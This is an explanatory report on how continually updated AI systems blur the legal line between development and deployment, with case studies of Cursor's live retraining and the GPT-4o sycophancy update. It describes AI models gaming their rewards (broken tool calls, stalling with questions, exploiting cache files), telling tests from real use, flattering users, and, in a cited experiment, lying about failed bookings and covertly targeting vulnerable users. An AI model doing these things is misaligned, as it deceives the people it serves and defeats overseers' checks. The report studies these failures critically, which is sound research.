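# Where model development ends and deployment begins for continually updated AI systems

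## How AI systems change after release, and the line the law draws

Most laws on artificial intelligence assume that a company first develops a system and then releases it for people to use. Development covers everything a company does to build and change a model or system before supplying it for use. Deployment means supplying and running it for real use, inside or outside the company that built it. This order suits products that stay the same after release, but many AI systems keep changing. Some companies retrain their models on user behaviour, some customers train a model further after obtaining it, and some agents keep notes that alter what they do the next day.

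### How developers build a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its responses depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the process of building such a model into stages.

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning a very large amount of data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its general abilities. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. They may also use reinforcement learning,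 which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Along the way they save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, and they eventually release one of these to the public.

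A company can change an AI system's behaviour considerably without changing the model inside it, because the model is only one part of the system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software. Many systems also have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language given to the model before the user's first message. An agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal by planning and using tools, such as a web browser or a store of notes, with limited human oversight.

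Release also tends to happen in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes model release, which gives others access to the model, from system deployment, which makes a working product available. A company can deploy a system internally well before releasing it to the public. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not ship it to the public until June. After release, developers gather feedback and often fine-tune the model again. The stages overlap and repeat in practice, so even the standard account of AI development includes returning to training after use.

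### Five ways a released system changes

The most direct break with the sequence is online learning, in which a running system updates itself from the data it receives in use. AI Engineer's reference page defines "online" as updating from single examples or small batches as they arrive, which has nothing to do with the internet. The broader term "continual learning" also covers updates in periodic batches. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that learns online. As an agent works through a stream of tasks, the system stores records of its attempts, and a separate process trains the weights on those records, reusing each one several times. This all happens behind an ordinary chat interface while the agent stays in service. On the one adversarial task tested, updating the weights helped the agent more on later tasks, and caused less forgetting, than leaving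 past experience in the text the model reads. The result may not carry over to other tasks.

Periodic reinforcement learning on deployment data keeps training separate from serving users but repeats the cycle quickly. The maker records how real users responded, trains a new checkpoint on those responses, tests it and replaces the old one with it. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives the example of Cursor, a coding assistant company that updates its Tab model several times a day. Morph sells a slower version to businesses. It advertises a model that it retrains on records of the customer's own agents, with a new checkpoint released each week after passing the customer's tests. In both cases, each version stays fixed while it is in use, unlike a system that learns online.

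Ordinary fine-tuning is slower still, and someone other than the maker can do it. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines Lab published the full weights of its model Inkling in July 2026 and offered it for fine-tuning on its customisation service, Tinker. Customers often use a cheaper technique called LoRA, which leaves the original weights untouched and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), describes how one hosting company, Fireworks AI, can keep hundreds of adapters on a single base model and select one for each request. Two people who think they are using the same model may therefore be getting answers from different weights.

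The remaining routes do not change the weights. Whoever controls the system prompt can rewrite it, and the new text takes effect as soon as the model reads it. Some agents have permission to edit their own instruction files. With persistent memory, the system stores text or files in one session and reads them in a later one. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which appears to remember its users because it saves chat information in a separate database and consults it when needed.

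An AI system's memory can store ways of working as well as facts about a user. *Learning on the Job* (2026) pairs a model with fixed weights with an external store. After each task, the system condenses the feedback into short written insights, saves them, and retrieves them when they are relevant to a later task. In one condition, the agent also received the correct resolution after each failure. The researchers then gave each of two models the other's store, on tasks that neither could solve unaided, and found that the memory transferred. A learned way of working can therefore stay in use after the model that learned it is replaced, and testing either model without the store would miss it.

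| Way of changing | What changes | How fast | Who controls it | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | The weights of the running system | Continuously, from single examples or small batches | The operator designs the procedure; incoming data determine much of the result | Yes |
| Periodic reinforcement learning on deployment data | The weights, through a new checkpoint | Several times a day (Cursor) to weekly (Morph) | The maker, or a contractor working for a customer | Yes |
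| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a small adapter added to them | Whenever someone runs a new round of training | The maker, or a customer with access to the weights or a training service | Yes, though with an adapter the original weights stay fixed |
| Edited instructions | The system prompt or instruction files | As soon as the model reads the new text | The maker, the business using the system, or sometimes the agent | No |
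| Persistent memory | Stored text or files | From one session to the next | Usually the agent writes; the user or operator may be able to inspect and delete | No |

Updates to a model's weights receive more scrutiny than changes to its memory or instructions. According to *Learning on the Job*, updating weights requires training infrastructure and "a fresh evaluation and safety cycle for every update", and it risks the model losing old abilities. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* identifies trust as the obstacle, since a team that lets a deployed model alter itself has to address privacy, poisoned data, testing and how to undo a bad change. Changing memory or instructions avoids most of these burdens, which gives organisations a reason to prefer it, but it can also change behaviour without triggering a new round of safety testing.

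How much this matters depends on how far text alone can change a model, and opinions differ. Patel compares an agent that relies on notes to a series of saxophone students who have never touched the instrument, each reading the previous student's notes. However many notes they accumulated, the last student would not play well at the first attempt. Mind Lab, a Chinese research laboratory whose views 极客公园 reports, similarly argues that giving a model information does not give it an ability it lacks. Both arguments concern skill, which Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, would class among a model's capacities (what it can do) rather than its propensities (what it tends to do). An agent needs no new skill to become more flattering or more hostile, and a few changed lines of instruction might be enough. The limits on what an agent can learn from notes therefore offer only modest reassurance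 about safety.

### Why the law uses a dividing moment

Legislators have practical reasons to attach duties to release. The usual training cycle produces a fixed model that can be tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a cycle in which a company collects feedback, fine-tunes a new version, evaluates it and then deploys it, and the model does not learn while users are talking to it. A government institute that tests the model for dangerous capabilities therefore examines the same model that people will use, and its findings remain valid until the next update.

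That reasoning is sound for the weights but weaker for the whole system, whose instructions and memory may change between updates. Even when nothing changes after release, which usefully makes tests repeatable, the tests can still be inaccurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from actual deployment.

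The moment that divides development from deployment also determines when legal duties begin. The EU AI Act uses two events to mark it. Placing on the market is the first supply of a system or model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. Putting into service is the supply of a system for its first use, either directly to the party that will use it or for the supplier's own use. A company that builds a tool for screening job applicants and runs it only on its own applicants puts the tool into service without placing it on the market.

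The same events help settle who carries the duties. The provider develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software firm sells the screening tool to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Wilf-Townsend observes that this sort of allocation works well as long as the companies that understand a model best also determine what it can do. He then imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, a software company that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually teaches the model to discriminate. The agent caused the change without intending it and is probably the least able of the three to detect it.

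The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change while in use, so that the same input may produce a different result. Because of the word "may", a system that never learns after deployment can still fall under the Act. Yet the guidelines, which do not bind courts, also divide a system's life cycle into two main phases, "building" and "use". Their explanation of adaptiveness refers to behaviour and does not mention weights, so an agent that changes its behaviour through stored notes arguably fits it, although the term "self-learning" leaves room for dispute.

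### Where the technology stood in late 2026

In December 2025 Wilf-Townsend wrote that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as a human brain does. Several companies have since released products aimed at continual learning, including Inkling. Mind Lab released Macaron V1 on 21 July 2026, within a week of Inkling. It adds four small adapters to a frozen base model of 744 billion parameters (roughly, weights). The adapters handle conversation, agent tasks, coding and generating user interfaces, and Mind Lab can add a new ability by training another adapter and plugging it in.

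Inkling and Macaron V1 both make a model easier to change after release, but neither learns from the public by itself. A customer decides to run the training with Inkling, and someone has to train each new adapter for Macaron V1. An article in 极客公园, first published in July 2026, describes the full cycle: a deployed model acts, gains experience, finds a training signal in that experience and updates its parameters with what it learned. The article concluded that no team had yet made the whole cycle work.

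In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a language model that can adjust its own weights in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, thought it might come to count as a major turning point. The researchers gave the model a damaged version of itself to repair, and larger models did better. Repairing known damage is a narrower task than learning safely from millions of people. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), from the same month, compares learning through the text an agent reads with learning through its weights. It found that reinforcement learning can refine how agents use the experience they have retained. Explaining an agent's conduct may therefore require looking at its memory and weights together.

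Fully automatic learning in a general-purpose model thus remained a research aim at the end of 2026, while rapid retraining, customer fine-tuning, editable instructions and persistent memory were already in commercial use. Patel expects regulation to lose the point between training and deployment as a basis, because it "will not be a meaningfully distinct category in the future". That forecast concerns future technology, but two questions can already be tested on systems in use. The first is whether development can still be separated from deployment when a system's maker, its users or the system itself keeps changing it. The second is whether, when such a system deceives, flatters or retaliates, the behaviour originated in training before release, in a later update, or in the instructions and memories it acquired in use.

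## Cursor's coding model, retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models, and it trains two of them, Tab and Composer, on what customers do in the editor. Its engineers have published how this training works and two ways it went wrong, which makes Cursor a good case for testing whether anyone can still separate development from deployment. Tab is an autocomplete model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a task the programmer describes.

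Cursor first trained Tab this way in 2025 and described the same method for Composer in March 2026, under the name "real-time RL" (reinforcement learning). Although this is periodic retraining and not online learning, Cursor cannot train the next checkpoint properly until it has deployed the current one, so deployment is a step in development.

### How Cursor first trained Tab on its users

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract people, so Tab sometimes needs to show nothing. One way to do this is to filter the suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives the example of GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant. In 2022, Copilot used a small separate model to score each suggestion on 11 features, and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor instead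 chose to train Tab itself to withhold poor suggestions.

It did so with a reward, a number attached to each thing the model does. In the engineers' simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model trained to maximise the reward will show only suggestions that have a better than one-in-four chance of being accepted. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion.

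To turn rewards into new weights, Cursor relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem. In its simplest form:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the user's code, a for the model's action, R for the reward and π for the probability that the model takes that action. The left side is the direction in which to change the weights to raise J, the average reward. In effect, training makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely.

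The E denotes an average over the actions of the model Cursor is currently training, so the data must be fresh. Suppose one checkpoint often suggests deleting unused code, users reject the suggestion, and the next update makes it rare. The old records contain thousands of rejected deletions but almost nothing about what the new checkpoint does instead. Training on them again would discourage a suggestion the model already rarely makes. Engineers call data "on-policy" when it comes from the model they are training, and the only way to get more of it is to deploy the new checkpoint and see how users respond. For Tab, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

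The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to ignore.

### The five-hour cycle

Composer goes through most of its training before it reaches users. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor took Kimi K2.5, a finished model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on a large body of mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85% of the computing for the later Composer 2.5, which has the same base, went into Cursor's own additional training.

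In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts gives a precise signal about which ones were good. A real user's request yields only one attempt, and a bad one wastes that person's time. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that live training cannot build a model from scratch, because people would not use a poor model and so would give it no feedback.

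Simulated sessions lack a realistic person, however. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that a programmer's computer is much easier to imitate than the programmer. Cassano also reports that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it then tries tricks to raise its reward. Training on real sessions avoids both difficulties. The cycle has six steps:

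1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users through Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them.
2. Software in the editor records how those users respond.
3. Cursor condenses billions of tokens (fragments of words or code) from these sessions into rewards.
4. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights and produces a new checkpoint.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to look for significant regressions.
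6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and its users supply the data for the next round.

The process takes about five hours. That speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, though the signal is still noisy and each update needs a very large batch of sessions. Cursor accepts slightly stale data in the simulated stage to keep its chips busy, but not in the live stage, where Cassano concedes that chips sit idle for long periods as a result.

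The tests in step 5 are the closest the cycle comes to a pre-release check. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions, which measures correctness, code quality, efficiency and how the agent interacts with people. Jackson and colleagues mention no test for deception or dangerous capabilities. Training on company data can also spoil such a benchmark. Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5*, its announcement of a later model, that it had accidentally trained the model on an old copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave it an advantage on CursorBench.

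### What the A/B test measured

Cursor A/B tested Composer 1.5, giving different groups of users different versions. It reported that agent edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users spend waiting, fell by 10.3%.

These gains are modest, though at Cursor's scale they could affect many edits. But the company gave no sample sizes, test length or margins of error, and did not say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points.

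The measures also leave a lot out. Latency does not measure code quality. An edit may persist because it is correct or because nobody looked at it closely, and a security flaw persists until someone finds it. A user who believes a false report that all the tests passed has no reason to complain.

The first two measures may also overlap with Composer's reward. Cassano declined to describe the reward in the interview, but both measures closely resemble the kind of user response that Cursor trains on. If they do overlap, the A/B test shows that training moved the model towards its target. Cursor would need separate evidence, such as expert review of the code some months later, to tell whether it chose the right target.

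### Two cases of reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a model scores well on its training reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the structured commands the model uses to read a file or run a program. Some tool calls are malformed and cannot run, and Cursor originally discarded those examples before training. Composer then began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since those attempts never received a negative reward. The engineers describe this as deliberate, but the gradient formula can explain it without assuming intent. A discarded example has no effect on the update, just as if its reward had been zero, while a genuine attempt that fails becomes less likely. On hard tasks, training therefore kept moving probability away from genuine attempts, and some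 of that probability could shift to broken calls.

Tab also receives zero reward for showing nothing. Cursor intended this, because showing nothing is the right choice when a suggestion would probably fail. In Composer, Cursor had accidentally let the model avoid a penalty in a similar way by making broken calls. It fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples, but did not explain how it had noticed the problem.

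In the second, subtler case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a lower score for bad code by not writing any. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, and any single question might look sensible. But nothing in the reward would have reversed the trend once Composer was asking too many, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, though it has not published the new formula.

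Both habits arose from rewards that Cursor computed from live use, so testing the model before its first release could not have revealed them. Both also came from a design decision by Cursor's engineers, and no user deliberately taught Composer to stall.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because every part of the system that collects and scores data can be exploited, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want working software and will object when they do not get it, so their complaints in effect serve as bug reports for each attempted hack.

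The training of Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, shows how simulated tasks can differ from ordinary work. To create practice tasks, Cursor removed features from working programs and asked the model to rebuild them. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. The first method works only because someone deleted the answer and left traces of it, which seldom happens in ordinary work, so live training offers fewer chances to use it.

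Cursor's own two cases are weaker support. Users who received broken tool calls were presumably annoyed, but Cursor's pipeline discarded those examples, so their annoyance never reached the training. In the clarifying-questions case, monitoring of the edit rate exposed the problem, and the engineers do not mention user complaints. Cursor also found the Composer 2.5 tricks with monitoring tools, in simulation, without any users. In the cases Cursor has explained, it caught the hacks by watching for odd behaviour.

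The engineers openly state that their argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, so that a higher reward means a better model. Reward hacking is the case in which it does not. Users can object only to what they notice, and Composer typically receives their feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A flaw that surfaces a month later comes too late to count against the checkpoint that wrote it. Users may also reward the wrong thing, as OpenAI found when it trained on thumbs-up data. Live users probably do make crude failures, such as code that does not run, harder to sustain. But the claim has little support for failures that please people or stay hidden, and users are harmed by those failures while Cursor looks for the cause.

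### 144 checkpoints in 30 days

At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor can ship at most 4.8 a day, or 144 in 30 days. The actual number will be lower because some checkpoints will fail their tests. Tab's faster cycle would allow at most 360 to 480 in the same period. The Tab engineers point out that other developers mostly give users a new model only as part of a named release every few months.

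It is hard to say which of the 144 is a release. Cursor announced Composer 1.5, 2 and 2.5 separately, so the simplest rule is to count each newly named model as a release. But that rule would treat Composer as the same product before and after it drifted from editing to asking questions, because the drift happened during live training.

Counting every checkpoint has the opposite problem. Each one is a new set of weights that Cursor supplies to customers, and a legislator could reasonably call that a release. But if each had to wait 30 days for government testers, the longest period of early access in the current US framework, Cursor could not collect on-policy data from it until customers began using it. The 144 rounds of training that Cursor could otherwise run in that time would shrink to about one. The wait would largely stop the training, rather than delay a finished product as it would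 for a conventional model.

A middle option is to count only checkpoints that differ substantially from earlier ones, but the result depends heavily on which earlier version they are compared with. If each checkpoint made 1% fewer edits than the last, a test against the previous version might never distinguish the change from noise. After 144 steps, though, the model would be making 76% fewer edits than at the start. A regulator using this approach would need to compare each new checkpoint with a fixed earlier version as well as with the previous one.

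Cassano expects the five-hour interval to lengthen as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work after several hours rather than a single edit after a few minutes. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Ten such versions, each updated every five hours, would produce up to 1,440 updates a month.

### What happened to the method after Composer 1.5

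Cursor has gone back to named releases for its newest and largest models. It trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch in July. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering how developers work and interact with agents. User behaviour therefore shaped the model, but through one large dataset before release. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, on a later model in the same line, describes a long training run on difficult problems and links to a model card, which gives that version's test results. Neither announcement mentions live retraining.

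SpaceX has bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, and on 30 November Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that the product was now called Grok Build. In early December Cursor still offered Composer 2.5 and still listed real-time RL among its work on Composer, although that entry refers to the March account. There is no public information on how often Composer 2.5 now changes.

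The technique is clearly no longer limited to Cursor. RLinf, an open-source project, set out to reproduce Tab's training, and its *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls Tab the first successful use of online reinforcement learning to improve a service in production. Morph already sells weekly retraining to businesses. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which worked with Cursor on Composer, thinks every company that builds applications on AI should look to Cursor's example, though Fireworks sells the infrastructure for doing so, which is a reason to discount his view a little.

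### When one interaction is both use and training

A programmer who rejects one of Composer's edits is using a service and, depending on a privacy setting, may also be producing a training example. Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* not to train on customer data when Privacy Mode is on. With the mode off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editor actions and train its models on them, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, which captured the terms in September 2026. Two colleagues can therefore use the same checkpoint while only one helps develop its successor. Both may then receive the successor, so people who keep their data private can still get a model shaped by other users.

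*Determining the applicable legal regime* (2024), guidance on European data protection law from the French regulator CNIL, treats development and deployment as separate processing of personal data, even when they overlap. Prompts and code often contain such data, for instance names and email addresses. Answering the programmer's request is then one kind of processing, and training on the exchange is another. Neither phase has to end before the other begins, so the distinction still applies when the model is retrained every five hours, whereas a release date no longer separates the two phases.

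Development and use can fall under the same legal regime even when they are separate processing. CNIL decides this by looking at their purpose. If a developer knows from the start how people will use the system, and develops it only for that purpose, the same regime generally covers both phases. If the eventual use is open, as with a general-purpose system, the regimes can differ. CNIL gives the example of a company that builds software to detect people crossing an area. If a shopping centre uses it to count visitors, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers both development and use. If the police use it to detect people in prohibited areas so they can be prosecuted, the GDPR still covers development, but special law enforcement rules cover the use.

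Composer fits the first situation fairly well, because Cursor trains it only for software engineering inside its own editor. Grok 4.5 does not, because Cursor describes it as the first model it has built for more than software engineering and suggests it for finance and legal work. The GDPR would probably govern Cursor's training of both models, but the purpose of that training has widened considerably. A programmer who left Privacy Mode off, expecting to improve a coding assistant, may have helped train a model that drafts contracts.

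## The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on its users' reactions, and in April 2025 the result was a version of ChatGPT that flattered people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what happened. Unlike Cursor, which retrains Composer every few hours, OpenAI prepared and tested each update before releasing it as a fixed set of weights. People therefore used the same weights that OpenAI had tested.

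Researchers call this kind of behaviour sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defines it narrowly as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. OpenAI described a wider problem in its second, longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), writing that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A test built on the narrow definition could miss much of this, because someone who is furious with a relative, for example, may not have said anything false.

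### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It monitored early usage and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, a change it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

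Sunday's fix, a new prompt, worked without retraining, so testing the weights alone would not have predicted how ChatGPT behaved on either Saturday or Monday morning. OpenAI does not mention running its usual pre-launch checks on the new prompt.

OpenAI had put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, but all kept the same name, so a count of releases by model name would include only the original one. OpenAI did not actively announce the April update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had given too little information.

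### How a new reward could favour flattery

OpenAI's post-training combines several rewards, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published behaviour rules (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The weight given to each reward shapes the finished model.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish the weights, explain what the primary reward measures or report an experiment that removed one change at a time.

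An invented example shows how the mechanism could work. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on thumbs. The flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs reward has a weight of w, the totals are:

honest: 0.8 + 0.3w

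flattering: 0.5 + 0.9w

The flattering answer wins when 0.6w is greater than 0.3, which means when w is above 0.5.

| Weight on thumbs (invented) | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Honest |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.86 | Honest |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.22 | Flattering |

With the same numbers, changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Adding thumbs at a weight of 0.4 leaves the honest answer ahead. So does cutting the weight on the primary reward from 1 to 0.7 without adding thumbs, which gives scores of 0.56 and 0.35. With both changes, however, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.71. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, and it reports that each of these had looked beneficial individually. It also evaluated the combined model, so the interaction explains how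 the problem could arise but not why the company missed it.

A small lead in reward can also produce a large change in behaviour. The training set-up in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* maximises reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point, and a number β sets how hard training pushes towards high-reward answers. For the ideal solution to that problem, the odds of flattery change as follows:

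new odds = old odds × e^(β × difference in reward)

In the last row of the table, the difference is 0.18. If the model originally flattered 10% of users, it would flatter about 40% at β = 10 and about 80% at β = 20. These values are also invented, but they show that the weights alone do not determine how far a model drifts.

It is unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's second account, the software developer Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had collected this data for years but apparently never used it this way. But OpenAI's first post describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of teaching its models. Perhaps the company had already used the data in another form and only made it a separate reward with this update. The first post attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback,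 which fits either reading, because people press the button before they find out whether the advice was good.

### Why the pre-launch checks did not stop it

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check. In one kind, offline evaluations, the model answered fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used in launch decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process.

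The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health, and checked models that might be at the frontier of capability for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. These tests could miss a user who wants reassurance about a bad decision, because that user is not malicious and may not mention any of these topics. OpenAI had some evaluations of deception and hallucination, but it used them mainly to track overall progress.

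The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. These are staff who know the Model Spec well and spend time talking to each new model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the update. But OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training reward. Composer's A/B test may have had the same overlap, and here it would make flattery look like an improvement. The test also looked at side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which flattery could raise too. (Since an A/B test supplies the model to real users, it also raises a legal question about whether deployment has already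 begun.)

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to trust the good numbers or the few experts who were uneasy, and it launched the update. Willison considers this decision the biggest mistake, and OpenAI agrees that it was the wrong call. Still, following the experts every time would be difficult, because a company can do little with a vague complaint about tone. A direct measure of sycophancy would have given the testers evidence for their concern.

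### The 2024 experiment with simulated users

Five months before the update, a controlled experiment had shown that training on user feedback could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a positive or negative rating, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process until the reward stopped rising. They used about 128,000 different opening situations in four settings:

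- When users wanted support for harmful wishes, such as a return to drug use, the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to ignore the failure or to talk the user out of the trip. Users could not see the error message.
- When users were undecided about a harmful act, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
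- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

In these runs every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy-like conversations in the first setting. The researchers therefore repeated that part with a mixed population, in which only some users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when those users were just 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from their described character and encouraged harm mainly among them. It treated the other 98% appropriately, so a test on typical users would have found almost nothing wrong.

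Standard tests missed the harmful behaviour. Scores on existing sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often barely changed after training, and in the 2% version they did not differ from the original model's. To prevent the behaviour, Williams and colleagues mixed in conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This reduced it only a little, although the model looked safer on benchmarks. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

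The main weakness is that no real people took part. The simulated users followed instructions about what to reward, and the researchers concede that the set-up for undecided users was unrealistic. They answer that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real people give such feedback. That is plausible, but it supports a claim about what this kind of training can do and provides little evidence of how often it happens in commercial products. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it did not depend on one model.

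### What later studies found

Meta has published a test with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when a user of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart emoji to a reply, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7), safety (0.3) and predicted hearts. The versions differed only in the weight of the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

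In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. Replies became noticeably more positive and bubbly, and heavy optimisation could lead the model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in the detailed comparison, although the introduction describes them as maintained, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. Safety fell because users seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, so the reward sometimes penalised proper refusals.

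Han and colleagues therefore confirm with real users that giving approval more weight can come at the expense of other goals. They did not measure manipulation or check whether the model endorsed bad decisions, so they do not confirm the more alarming findings of Williams and colleagues.

In a closer follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model, to please simulated users, and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then showed the model 1,000 real posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The community had judged half the posters at fault. The researchers counted a reply as an endorsement only if it cleared the poster and named no fault.

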